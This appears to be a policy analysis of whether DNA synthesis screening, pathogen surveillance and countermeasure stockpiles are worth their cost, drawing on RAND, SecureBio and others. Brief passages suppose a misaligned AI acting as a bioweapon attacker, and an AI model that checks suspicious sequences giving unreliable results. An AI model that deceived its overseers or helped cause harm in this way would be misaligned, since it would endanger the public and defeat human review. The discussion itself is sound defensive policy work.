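Screening is most useful against human misuse. An individual or small group usually cannot make long stretches of DNA and has to buy them, which gives the supplier a chance to notice. RAND estimates that a legal requirement would stop 35 per cent of attacks, with a range of 23 to 49 per cent, after allowing for some attackers going elsewhere. Most of the remaining attacks succeed in RAND's model because EU law does not bind suppliers outside the EU. The estimate cannot be checked against real attacks, since nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon.

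A state programme can make its own DNA, so screening would do little to stop it. Record-keeping might help intelligence agencies if a programme still bought some material commercially, but a government that wanted secrecy would have good reason not to buy any. If half the attack risk in RAND's model came from states that screening could not affect, the average benefit from stopping attacks would fall from €2.3 billion to about €1.15 billion a year.

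Screening's value against misaligned AI is disputed. Supporters argue that an AI system would still need physical material, and that a company's checks would put a person between the design and the finished DNA. This argument is most plausible for an early system that depends on ordinary suppliers. Screening would hardly affect a system that already controlled laboratories, which would be in much the same position as a state. A funder has little basis for quantifying either case.

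In the baseline scenario, screening might even slow the response to a natural outbreak. Scientists who study a dangerous virus need to order its genes, and screening software is designed to flag those orders. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once built a synthetic Ebola virus to test more quickly whether treatments in use would work. A few days' delay to such work could matter in an emergency. Providers could reduce the problem by approving laboratories in advance, and the Institute for Progress proposes a shared system in which researchers prove their legitimacy once instead of to every company.

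Accidents complicate the case against screening in the baseline scenario, because a laboratory could cause an outbreak without an attack. RAND assumes that accidents account for about half the total risk. It attributes half of the accident risk to laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, where screening would have no effect, and expects screening to stop almost all accidents at other laboratories. The resulting benefit averages €1.8 billion a year, nearly three times the cost of a legal requirement. If that is right, screening would be worthwhile even without attacks, and so might be no-regret in the loose sense.

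That conclusion is fragile because the accident figure depends on the same 1 per cent chance of a pandemic and on roughly splitting the risk in half. If the chance were 0.3 per cent, the benefit from preventing accidents would fall to about €540 million a year, or somewhat more because not all of it comes from pandemics, which is close to the €660 million cost. At 0.2 per cent, the benefit would probably fall below the cost. A funder who doubts that accidental orders are a major source of pandemic risk should treat screening as a measure against attacks.

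### Low-regret, and what would change that

Screening isn't strictly no-regret, because if there are no accidents or attacks that it could have prevented, a government would have done better to spend nothing on it. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

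Screening has a better claim to be low-regret. A legal requirement would cost the EU about €6.6 billion over ten years, which would be the regret from adopting it if there were nothing for it to prevent. If it would have prevented one pandemic of the size RAND assumes, the regret from not adopting it would be about €20 trillion. Minimax regret would favour screening on these figures, but it would do so however small the chance of success, so the break-even point is more informative. The policy is worth its cost if it has a better than 1 in 3,000 chance of preventing one such pandemic in the decade.

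Whether €660 million a year is a small loss depends on who pays it. Public authorities would pay about €19 million, less than 3 per cent of the total, so a government could adopt the policy without giving up much else in its biosecurity budget. Providers and researchers would pay nearly all the rest. RAND expects the cost of ordering synthetic DNA to rise by about 20 per cent if providers pass all their screening costs on to customers. That would add at most 0.2 per cent to research budgets, because synthetic DNA usually accounts for less than 1 per cent of them. Small companies would find it harder to absorb the cost than large ones.

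On RAND's central estimates, total costs would have to rise about sixfold to cancel the benefits. If the chance of a pandemic were 0.3 per cent and the benefits fell in proportion, they would be only about €1.2 billion a year, and doubling the costs would cancel them.

Costs are most likely to grow through delays and refusals. Providers now reject fewer than 0.001 per cent of orders by mistake, but they face no legal penalty for filling one they should have refused. Under a legal requirement, RAND expects them to flag between 0.5 and 4 per cent of orders and to release 95 to 99 per cent of those after review. It also expects customers to place 0.6 per cent fewer orders because of higher prices, worry about the law, or research moving abroad. The policy would stop being worthwhile if more than 11 per cent of current research stopped or left the EU. That is far above RAND's estimate, which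 relies on interviews and its own predictions of how costs would change.

RAND finds that a legal requirement for unscreened suppliers to screen would fail the cost-benefit test if compliance were below 20 per cent. In the Institute for Progress model, 20 per cent coverage achieves almost nothing, but that model is about determined attackers. RAND also counts accidents and attackers who know little about the rules, and partial coverage does help with those. A law with 30 per cent compliance could therefore be worth its cost while doing little to stop a determined attacker.

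A government can also repeal a screening law that stops working, which would end most of the annual cost. Regular tests of the software and of providers would show when the law had stopped working, provided that NIST, or whichever agency is responsible, has the money to run them.

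## Does pathogen surveillance qualify?

Natural outbreaks happen every year, so pathogen surveillance, unlike synthesis screening, can repay some of its cost even if nobody ever attacks. How much surveillance helps depends on how many people have caught the disease by the time it is detected, and on what health officials do next.

### Known and unexpected pathogens

Most surveillance looks for known diseases. Doctors report cases, hospitals test patients for a list of likely causes, and health agencies run similar tests on wastewater. The usual test is PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) rates targeted methods like PCR as the fastest and most sensitive, but they can find a pathogen only if someone has already designed a test for it.

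Targeted wastewater tests have worked well for measles. The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* describes two examples published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In Mesa County, Colorado, wastewater tested positive about a week before a doctor confirmed two cases. Health officials then traced 225 of the patients' contacts and found five more cases. In Oregon, researchers later tested stored sewage and found the virus in samples taken about ten weeks before the first reported cases of an outbreak that took 15 weeks to stop. The Oregon result shows only how early a warning could have come.

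Metagenomic sequencing can find pathogens that nobody was looking for, but searching wastewater this way is expensive. According to SecureBio's *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, human viruses account for only about 1 in 10,000 of the sequences that CASPER, a network of American laboratories, reads from wastewater, and most of the rest come from bacteria. As a compromise, laboratories can use hybrid capture, in which molecular probes pull out material from a chosen panel of pathogens before sequencing.

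CASPER has shown that the broad method can be very sensitive. SecureBio, a member of the network, reports that the method picked up a single measles case in an area of more than a million people. SecureBio also notes that judging the method's sensitivity requires knowing how many cases it missed.

### From sample to response

The sequencing itself is fairly quick. Grimm says in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that suitable equipment can turn a nasal swab into data in under 24 hours and a wastewater sample in under 48. Yet in 2026 SecureBio was taking fourteen days to get from a sample to a result officials could use, and its network's record was seven. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to reduce the total time to three days within a year. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport, automated preparation and better data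 handling.

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| An infected person starts to shed the pathogen | Depends on the disease |
| Staff collect the next sample | 3.5 days on average if they sample weekly |
| The laboratory produces a usable result | 14 days at SecureBio in 2026, with a target of 3 |
| Experts work out whether the result is real | Several days in a 2025 false alarm |
| Officials agree on a response and start it | More than five weeks in Britain in autumn 2020 |

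*Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026) describes the 2025 false alarm. A contractor sequencing American wastewater found fragments of the COVID-19 virus along with material that looked synthetic, and could not rule out something malicious. Public health leaders received the report just before a holiday weekend. It was full of technical language and did not explain how the samples were collected. Experts took several days to establish that the material was a laboratory contaminant, and a real outbreak would have kept growing during that time.

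### The cost of an earlier alarm

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, calculated how much sequencing a laboratory would have to do each week to find 100 fragments of a virus before a given share of the population had caught it. They used 481 wastewater samples from four earlier studies and compared the amount of each virus in the samples with estimates of how many local people had it.

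The table gives the annual costs of untargeted and hybrid-capture sequencing for one site. These costs cover only laboratory processing and sequencing. The untargeted ranges come from three American datasets and the hybrid-capture ranges from two of them.

| Virus and method | Alarm before 1% have caught it | Alarm before 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to norovirus, untargeted | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
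| Similar to the COVID-19 virus, untargeted | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| Similar to the COVID-19 virus, hybrid capture | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

In a city of a million people, 1 per cent is 10,000 infections and 0.01 per cent is 100. Norovirus is cheaper to find because it infects the gut and so reaches the sewers in large amounts. Costs vary enormously even for the same virus, which Grimm and colleagues attribute to differences in sewers and laboratory methods. Hybrid capture has a low cost here only because the COVID-19 virus was on the panel. For a new virus not on the panel, a planner has to assume costs closer to the untargeted ones.

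These figures also make some cheaper offers look less impressive. Adalja and colleagues describe a programme in Houston that does metagenomic tests for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, testing twice a week would cost $52,000 a year per site, or $52 million for 1,000 sites. In the sensitivity study, that much money was barely enough to find a norovirus-like pathogen by the time 1 per cent of people had caught it, and only in the most favourable dataset. The comparison is rough because sequencing prices have been falling, but a low price per sample may mean that each sample is sequenced less.

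Nasal swabs may be better value than wastewater sampling for detecting respiratory viruses. In *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, Kaufman and Rice (2024) compared spending about $1 million a year on each method to look for an obviously engineered virus that sheds like the COVID-19 virus. In their simulation, about half as many people had caught the virus by the time it was detected with swabs as with wastewater sampling. They warn readers not to take the results too seriously, because they know many of the inputs only to within a factor of ten.

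Grimm proposes a national American system costing up to $100 million a year. Swabbing travellers at 20 airports would cost $44 million and detect a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015 per cent of air travellers had caught it. Testing aircraft wastewater at six airports would cost $10 million and detect a different set of pathogens before 0.04 per cent had. Another $26 million would pay for sequencing respiratory samples from patients who had tested negative for known diseases. Both percentages are for air travellers, so they are most relevant to a disease arriving from abroad. If an outbreak began inside the country, a larger share of residents than of travellers might have caught it before it was detected.

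Most of these estimates come from one group, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, where Grimm, Kaufman and Rice all worked. It is now SecureBio's detection team and needs funders for this kind of work. The group is open about its uncertainties, but a government should want independent estimates before it builds a national system.

### The value of twelve days

Suppose infections double every three days, and 16,000 people have caught a disease when the response begins. If the alarm and the response had both come twelve days, or four doublings, earlier, there would have been only 16,000 ÷ 2⁴ = 1,000 people to find, treat and isolate.

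If officials receive the earlier alarm but wait twelve days before acting, the number is 16,000 again and the surveillance has gained nothing. More generally, if the alarm comes A days earlier, officials take W days longer to act on it and infections double every T days, the number at the start of the response falls by a factor of

2^((A − W) / T)

With A = 12, W = 6 and T = 3, the gain shrinks from sixteenfold to fourfold. Each day is also less valuable when the disease spreads more slowly. If infections doubled once a week, twelve days would give only about a 3.3-fold gain.

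The same arithmetic can help choose between more sequencing and faster work. Raising the alarm at 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent is a hundredfold improvement in sensitivity, but at a three-day doubling time it gains only about 20 days. In the cheapest of the three datasets for a virus like COVID-19, it would raise each site's annual cost from $144,000 to $1.98 million. Reducing the laboratory's delay from 14 days to 3 would gain 11 days, equivalent to a nearly 13-fold improvement in sensitivity, without any more sequencing. Because each doubling of sensitivity gains only one doubling time, a system that already sequences deeply may benefit more from spending additional money on couriers.

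Reducing the delay after the alarm may be cheaper still, because a government could do much of the work without buying more sequencing machines. According to Adalja and colleagues, some surveillance programmes have no link to the local officials who would have to act on their findings, and in some cases nobody routinely sends airport results to the cities nearest the airports. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends deciding in advance who interprets an alarm, who has authority to act and what response each level of concern should trigger.

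A smaller outbreak at the start of the response also doesn't guarantee a smaller epidemic. If the response stops the disease from growing, starting with one sixteenth of the infections could prevent most of the harm. But if the response is too weak to stop it, about as many people may eventually fall ill, just twelve days later. The delay might help hospitals prepare, but it would be worth far less.

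### American budgets

From 2020 to 2025, the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance, which covers targeted and untargeted sequencing. Adalja and colleagues say this paid for airport programmes, research and about 1,500 sampling sites covering some 45 per cent of the population. Funding fell to about $155 million in the 2026 financial year, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. Wastewater monitoring makes up most of this work. In January 2026, The Independent reported a proposal to cut the national wastewater system from about $125 million a year to about $25 million.

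Congress may reject the latest cuts. It largely rejected the previous year's much larger reduction in the health department's budget, according to Fierce Biotech's *White House floats 12.5% budget cut for HHS in FY2027*. In October, Faust's *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* (2026) predicted that Congress would also reject the new plan to reorganise the department and cut its funding. But genomic surveillance lost more than half its money in 2026 even though Congress protected the department's overall budget. Most of that money had come from temporary emergency grants, which protecting the ordinary budget does not replace.

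mSCAPE, a British metagenomic programme, uses samples from hospital patients. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security considers it a promising advance, along with Biothreat Radar, a proposed American system meant to identify new pathogens within 24 hours.

### Natural outbreaks

The case for calling surveillance loosely no-regret is strongest in the baseline scenario. Besides detecting measles, wastewater testing helped American doctors choose antibody treatments that worked against the COVID-19 variants spreading locally. PulseNet, an American network that compares bacteria from people with food poisoning, prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses and saves $500 million a year. Because PulseNet tests patients for known bacteria, its record supports surveillance in general more than it supports metagenomic sequencing.

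Pandemics add much more to the expected benefit. *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a system like the national wastewater network could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic similar to COVID-19. For about 340 million Americans, that is roughly $500 billion. With a 2 per cent annual chance of such a pandemic, a $360 million programme would break even if it saved the country $18 billion each time one occurred, which is less than 4 per cent of the estimate. The programme would therefore still pay for itself on average if the estimate were far too high, provided officials act on the warnings.

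The case for adding metagenomic sequencing is less certain, because only the benefits that cheaper methods would miss should count. In an ordinary year, targeted tests can track measles and influenza for less money. To break even, Grimm's $100 million system would have to save the United States $5 billion in each COVID-scale pandemic, beyond what doctors and targeted tests would save. That seems likely if the system gives even a few extra days' warning and the government uses them.

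How much earlier surveillance detects an outbreak depends on the disease. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) simulated three ways of deciding when to use metagenomic sequencing in a deployed military population. In their main case, continuous environmental sampling detected outbreaks earlier than systems triggered by wearable sensors or patients' symptoms. Its lead shrank when the disease spread very easily, when people became infectious sooner after catching it, or when more of them had symptoms. If most infected people quickly fall ill, doctors may notice the outbreak almost as soon as sampling detects it.

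There is little systematic evidence of how existing programmes have performed. Adalja and colleagues recommend a review of which outbreaks the federally funded systems detected over the past five years, and by what method. Until someone does this, the case for routine benefits depends partly on examples of success, which agencies are more likely to publicise than the outbreaks they missed.

Surveillance is not strictly no-regret even if it comfortably repays its cost. In a year when the main outbreak is an influenza strain that doctors identify immediately, the government might save more lives by spending the same money on vaccination.

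### Deliberate outbreaks

Sick people shed a pathogen regardless of who released it, so surveillance is useful against attacks by individuals, states and AI systems. An attacker might evade synthesis screening by finding another supplier of materials, but that wouldn't evade surveillance. The value of surveillance therefore depends less than that of screening on how the risk is divided among these attackers, though this doesn't make surveillance equally effective against all of them.

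Pathogen surveillance is probably most effective against an individual or small group whose attack begins in one place, where officials could concentrate their response. A state might be able to start outbreaks in several places at once. If equal outbreaks began in 16 cities instead of one, the country would have about 16 times as many infections when the first city reached its alarm threshold. That would cancel the gain from the twelve-day example, and local health teams would find it harder to help one another.

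Sequencing might also help identify a state attacker. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps virus in wastewater downstream from an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so SecureBio concluded that the virus had probably come from someone vaccinated shortly before flying in. Investigators could look for similar clues to the origin of an engineered pathogen. But a match with a known strain would rarely prove who had used it, and a government could deny responsibility, so intelligence agencies would need other evidence.

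Surveillance could still give people time to respond to an outbreak caused by a misaligned AI, but a capable system might account for it when planning. AI is also now part of the surveillance. SecureBio uses leading models to check suspicious sequences, which has cut human review by about 80 per cent. If one of those models were misaligned, its checks might be unreliable when people most needed them. A funder worried about this scenario should therefore pay to keep some independent human review, even though it is slower.

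The case for pathogen surveillance is weaker in every attack scenario if the pathogen spreads unnoticed for a long time. Environmental sampling has its largest advantage over diagnosis by doctors when many infected people have no symptoms, but it can still detect an outbreak late. If the pathogen is scarce in the samples, or spreads mainly in places without sampling sites, thousands of people may have caught it before either method detects it. Adding sites and combining wastewater sampling with swabs would narrow these gaps but would cost more.

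### False alarms

False alarms will greatly outnumber real pandemics. Suppose a country tests 1,000 sites twice a week and gets one false alarm for every 10,000 samples. It will have about ten false alarms a year. If the annual chance of a COVID-scale pandemic is 2 per cent, that is roughly 500 false alarms for every such pandemic, too many for any government to close schools each time.

Existing surveillance systems have already produced misleading signals. False positives from BioWatch, an American programme that monitors city air for biological attacks, damaged its relationship with state and local officials. In 2024, several wastewater sites detected genetic material from H5 bird flu, and health agencies spent a lot of effort looking for human infections. The virus turned out to have come from milk-processing plants and farm vehicles. Measurements of the amount of virus in sewage are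 also noisy. *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance* (Nauta, McManus and colleagues, 2023) simulated Danish wastewater and found that the measured concentration varied even when the number of people shedding the COVID-19 virus stayed the same.

Supporters reply that an alarm should first trigger a cheap check, such as a repeat test or a second sample from the same site. Ten repeat tests a year would cost almost nothing. Officials also need to know what to expect in each place. For example, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points out that anthrax occurs naturally in the soil around Uvalde, Texas, whereas a Nipah virus result in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error. This reply is convincing if the checks take hours, but waiting a week to rule out false alarms would use up much of the time that surveillance gained.

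### Privacy and competition for money

Metagenomic sequencing can also read human DNA from a sample, and wastewater results can reveal how common HIV or drug use is in a neighbourhood. Most programmes study whole populations instead of individuals. Grimm proposes removing human genetic material before publishing the data. This deals with the most obvious danger to individuals, but it doesn't protect a small community from stigma if officials announce that a disease is spreading there. Adalja and colleagues therefore want explicit rules on what programmes keep, report and share. Such rules could delay an alarm slightly, but without them a programme could lose public consent and have to end.

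Competition with ordinary public health spending is harder to resolve. A local health department facing a measles outbreak may reasonably prefer hiring nurses to searching for pathogens that have never appeared. Grimm's proposed system would cost more than the $70 million that the president requested for all genomic surveillance in 2027. If the government cut routine programmes to pay for it, the public could lose yearly benefits in exchange for protection it might not need for decades.

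Adalja and colleagues reply that the two uses can share staff, laboratories and reporting systems, and that routine work keeps these ready for an emergency. That is true of a system that tests the same sample for measles and for unknown pathogens, but not if the money for sequencing is taken from the budget of the teams that follow up the results. In Mesa County, the wastewater test gave officials a week's notice, but they found the other five cases by contacting 225 people.

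## Do stockpiled countermeasures qualify?

An early warning is worth more if officials have something to hand out when it arrives. A stockpile can provide that, but the word covers three very different kinds of purchase. The first is products that work against a single agent, such as the smallpox and anthrax vaccines. The second is general protection that works against many diseases, even before anyone has identified them. This is mainly respirators (masks that seal to the face and filter the air) and other protective equipment. The third is standing capacity, where governments pay to keep factories, materials and trained staff ready to make a new vaccine quickly.

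### The cost of keeping a stockpile

Governments have to replace products that expire, so the yearly cost depends on how long the contents last. If the full stock costs P to buy, lasts L years and costs S a year to store, the annual cost is roughly

P / L + S

When storage is cheap, doubling the shelf life almost halves the annual cost. Drugs can remain usable past the expiry date on the label. *Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon et al., 2006) reports American government tests of 122 stored drugs, in which 88 per cent of the batches qualified for an extension of at least a year. Vaccines are usually less durable. BioThrax, the older American anthrax vaccine, has a shelf life of four years.

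The US Strategic National Stockpile holds drugs, vaccines and supplies for emergencies. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department, runs the stockpile. Its operating plan gives the stockpile's budget as $980 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026 (ASPR 2026). The president requested $938 million for 2027, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

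ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that the stockpile needs about $6.5 billion for 2027 to 2029. Funding of $1 billion a year would leave it about $3.5 billion short. ASPR gives the shortfall as $4.2 billion because it assumed a 2026 budget of only $750 million. The $6.5 billion estimate doesn't account for competing priorities, so it reflects what specialists would like to buy, which may be more than is worth buying.

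The table gives ASPR's estimates of what it will cost to restock the main smallpox and anthrax products in 2029.

| Product | Type | Cost in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| JYNNEOS | Smallpox vaccine | $120 million |
| TPOXX, capsules and intravenous | Smallpox antiviral | $96.3 million |
| ANTHIM | Anthrax antitoxin | $112.5 million |
| NUZYRA | Antibiotic for anthrax | $37.5 million |
| CYFENDUS | Anthrax vaccine | $30 million |

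The total is about $396 million, or two fifths of the stockpile's 2026 budget. That would maintain current stocks without raising them to the quantities officials recommend. These figures warrant some caution because ASPR estimates the five-year cost of restocking all products at $854 million in its text, but the amounts in its table add up to $2.8 billion.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the health department committed nearly $5 billion to stockpile purchases from 2015 to 2021, not counting COVID-19 money, and that most of it was for smallpox and anthrax. The stockpile held most of the recommended types of product, but often in smaller quantities than reviewers had advised.

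The cost of respirators depends mainly on whether they are reusable. Disposable ones, called N95s in America, usually have a labelled shelf life of about five years. Reusable ones have a rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters, and can last ten years or more in storage. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, counted about 55 million essential workers in the United States in 2020. The next table shows what it might cost to protect all of them for 125 working days, assuming $1 for a disposable respirator, replaced daily, and $40 for a reusable one with spare filters.

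| | Disposable | Reusable |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respirators | 6.9 billion | 55 million |
| Purchase cost | $6.9 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Shelf life | 5 years | 10 years |
| Annual cost, before storage | $1.4 billion | $220 million |

These figures are rough and leave out the cost of making sure each respirator fits. But the difference is large enough to remain even if the prices are off by a sizeable amount. Reusable respirators would also take up far less warehouse space.

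Standing capacity costs the most. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimate that a worldwide programme would cost $60 billion to set up and $5 billion a year to maintain. Factories don't expire on a fixed date as vaccines do, but equipment wears out and staff forget procedures they never use. Emergent BioSolutions, an American company with a contract to keep capacity in reserve, contaminated vaccine it was making for Johnson & Johnson during COVID-19. ASPR wants to pay for yearly production runs, which would test the factories and add to the stored supply.

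### Past decisions that governments came to regret

Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. Past stockpiling decisions should likewise be judged on what officials could have known at the time, separately from how they turned out.

In early 1976, an American soldier died of an influenza strain that resembled the one from 1918. The government decided to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the campaign. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused about 450 extra cases (roughly one per 100,000 vaccinations) of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse people.

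Buying the vaccine was reasonable. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans. If the vaccine would have saved 100,000 lives in a repeat, even a 1 per cent chance of one meant an expected 1,000 lives saved, at $135,000 each. Starting the injections in October is harder to defend, because months had passed without the virus spreading beyond the soldier's base. Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), who reviewed the campaign in *The Swine Flu Affair*, criticised officials for treating production and vaccination as a single decision.

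The government faced a similar choice over smallpox in December 2002, as it prepared to invade Iraq. It planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers before any attack, but only about 40,000 took part. Some of them developed heart inflammation, and no attack came. *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette, Boer and colleagues, 2003) estimated that vaccinating health workers across the country would cause 25 deaths, and that vaccinating the public as well would cause 482. The paper weighed the vaccine's harm against the deaths it might prevent, and favoured vaccinating health workers unless an attack was very unlikely, but the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely.

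Whether that decision was sound therefore depends on the odds officials had reason to believe, and the intelligence about Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong. But the vaccine can protect people if given in the first few days after exposure, so keeping it in storage would have preserved much of the benefit with none of the side effects. In both 1976 and 2003, most of the regret came from using a product early, and a government can stockpile a product without doing that.

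Britain's purchase of oseltamivir, an influenza drug sold as Tamiflu, went wrong in a different way. The government spent £424 million on the drug between 2006 and 2013. In 2014, after obtaining full reports of the manufacturer's trials, Tom Jefferson and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions.

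Ministers made a poor decision even given what they knew, because they committed the money without insisting on seeing all the trial results. Asking would have taken almost no effort. It's less clear that they should have bought no oseltamivir. Muthuri and colleagues (2014) studied about 29,000 people hospitalised during the 2009 pandemic and found fewer deaths among those who took drugs of this type. The study wasn't randomised, and the manufacturer of oseltamivir funded it, so it doesn't settle whether these drugs prevent deaths. A drug with a modest chance of preventing deaths could still have been worth buying in case a much deadlier influenza arrived.

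The mask stockpile led to the opposite regret, that of buying too little. The United States handed out about 85 million N95s during the 2009 pandemic and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 it had about 12 million, while officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe year. Replacing all 85 million at $1 each would have cost less than 2 per cent of the nearly $5 billion that GAO counted for 2015 to 2021.

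The government neglected masks because hospitals buy them every day, whereas only governments buy much smallpox vaccine. ASPR still gives priority to products without a commercial market. That works when one region has an emergency and suppliers elsewhere can help, but in a pandemic every hospital wants masks in the same month. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively*, a report by the health department's inspector general, recommends reducing this danger and criticises the reliance on foreign suppliers and last-minute deliveries. Not replacing the 85 million masks was therefore a bad decision as well as an unlucky one, although replacing them would still have left an enormous shortage.

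Even general protection can fail if planners choose it with one disease in mind. Britain had a large store of protective equipment, but it had planned for influenza. In June 2019, advisers recommended adding gowns, but the government had not bought them when COVID-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. According to the National Audit Office, the government spent £12.5 billion between February and July 2020 on protective equipment that would have cost about £2.5 billion at 2019 prices.

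Smallpox vaccine, stockpiled in case of a terrorist attack, proved useful in 2022 because it also protects against mpox, a related virus that had begun spreading in many countries. Americans received more than a million doses of the vaccine JYNNEOS, but when the outbreak began the U.S. stockpile had only about 2,400 doses ready to use. The government had let some 20 million expire while it waited for a freeze-dried version that would last longer. It was reasonable to prefer that version, but the government should have maintained the old stock until the new one was ready. GAO also found that during both COVID-19 and mpox, states and other authorities were unsure how to request supplies, which caused delays.

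### The economic case for vaccine capacity

Making enough COVID-19 vaccine for 70 per cent of humanity took about two years from detection of the virus. Glennerster and colleagues attribute most of that delay to expanding production after regulators approved the vaccines. Their programme would keep enough capacity ready to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited for a pandemic before investing.

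They first estimate the frequency and severity of pandemics. Using a corrected version of Marani and colleagues' data, they put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1 per cent a year, half the figure in the original paper. They base the range of severity on epidemics since 1600 and the frequency on the past 20 years, and exclude any pandemic worse than the highest credible estimate for 1918.

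They then put a dollar value on the harm from each pandemic. They value a life at $1.3 million, a worldwide average, and estimate economic losses from five past epidemics, including COVID-19. The expected loss comes to $712 billion a year: $519 billion from deaths, $112 billion from lost output and $81 billion from lost learning.

Finally, they compare two ways of fighting the next significant pandemic, which they define as one at least half as intense as COVID-19. In both, manufacturers start production before they know whether a vaccine will work. The only difference is whether governments have paid for extra capacity in advance. The figures below are present values in billions of 2021 dollars, so future costs and benefits count for less than immediate ones.

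| | With advance capacity | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, after renting out spare capacity | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Benefit | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The model allows for a good deal of failure. It assumes only an 80 per cent chance that at least one vaccine works, and that only 30 per cent of capacity is already producing a successful vaccine when regulators approve it. It also assumes that vaccines can remove at most half the harm, because treatments may reduce some of it and some people will refuse vaccination.

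The result is hard to overturn by changing one assumption. Halving the chance of a pandemic lowers the gain from $504 billion to $293 billion. When Glennerster and colleagues changed one assumption at a time, the programme did worse than waiting only at extreme values, such as pandemics 20 times rarer than they assume or vaccines that remove no more than 3 per cent of the harm. Several errors together would matter more, but the gain would still be well over $100 billion if the chance of a pandemic were halved and vaccines removed 30 per cent of the harm.

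These figures exclude deliberate attacks because they are based on the frequency of past epidemics. On these figures, capacity is worthwhile in the baseline scenario, and attacks would add to its value. A programme run by the United States alone would bring it a net gain of $61 billion, or $183 a person, and one run by Brazil alone would bring Brazil $15 billion. Other countries would benefit too, because a country with its own factories doesn't compete for their supplies, so governments are tempted to wait for others to pay.

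The estimate compares the programme with late investment in vaccines, but doesn't show that $60 billion would do more good there than in hospitals or surveillance. Glennerster and colleagues argue that spare capacity for protective equipment is worth less than spare vaccine capacity because the equipment is easier to make. That may be true over a year, but in the spring of 2020 hospitals could not wait for new factories. The model also bases its assumptions about how vaccination reduces harm on COVID-19. If an engineered disease did most of its damage in three months, a six-month vaccination campaign would come too late for most of its victims.

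### The American mRNA cancellations

Capacity also has to survive changes of government. On 5 August 2025, HHS, the US health department, announced that it was winding down its work on mRNA vaccines, which give the body genetic instructions for making part of a virus. Manufacturers can switch an mRNA production line to a new disease more easily than most other vaccine lines. The department ended or reduced 22 projects worth nearly $500 million under BARDA, the agency within ASPR that funds countermeasure development. It cancelled contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech and rejected proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi, among others. A few projects in their final stages could finish, but BARDA would start no new ones.

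Earlier that year, the department had also withdrawn funding for an mRNA bird flu vaccine, which cost its developer $766 million, according to Times News Global's *Moderna Loses $766 Million for Bird Flu Vaccine Development Amid Controversy* (2025).

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to move the money to vaccines he called safer and broader, including ones made from whole viruses. His claim has some basis, because protection against catching COVID-19 fades within months. But a pandemic vaccine is mainly meant to prevent severe illness and death, and Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS Announces Wind-Down of mRNA Vaccine Development Activities* (2025) cites reporting that mRNA vaccines do this. In AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA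 Vaccine Development* (2025), the vaccine scientist Paul Offit calls them "remarkably safe and effective" and says the cuts could leave the country vulnerable in a pandemic.

Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, gave a different reason in 2026. BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026) reports him saying that the government still believed in the technology, but that companies had made over $50 billion from mRNA vaccines and "can fund their own research". This argument is much stronger for vaccines with a regular market, such as seasonal influenza, than for capacity that may sit idle for decades, because companies would keep little of the benefit from that capacity. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2021 the capacity to make one course of vaccine a year was worth $5,800 to society, while companies were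 selling COVID-19 vaccines for between $6 and $40.

The FDA had also declined to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine earlier that month. An FDA advisory panel has since unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine, according to a headline in BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*.

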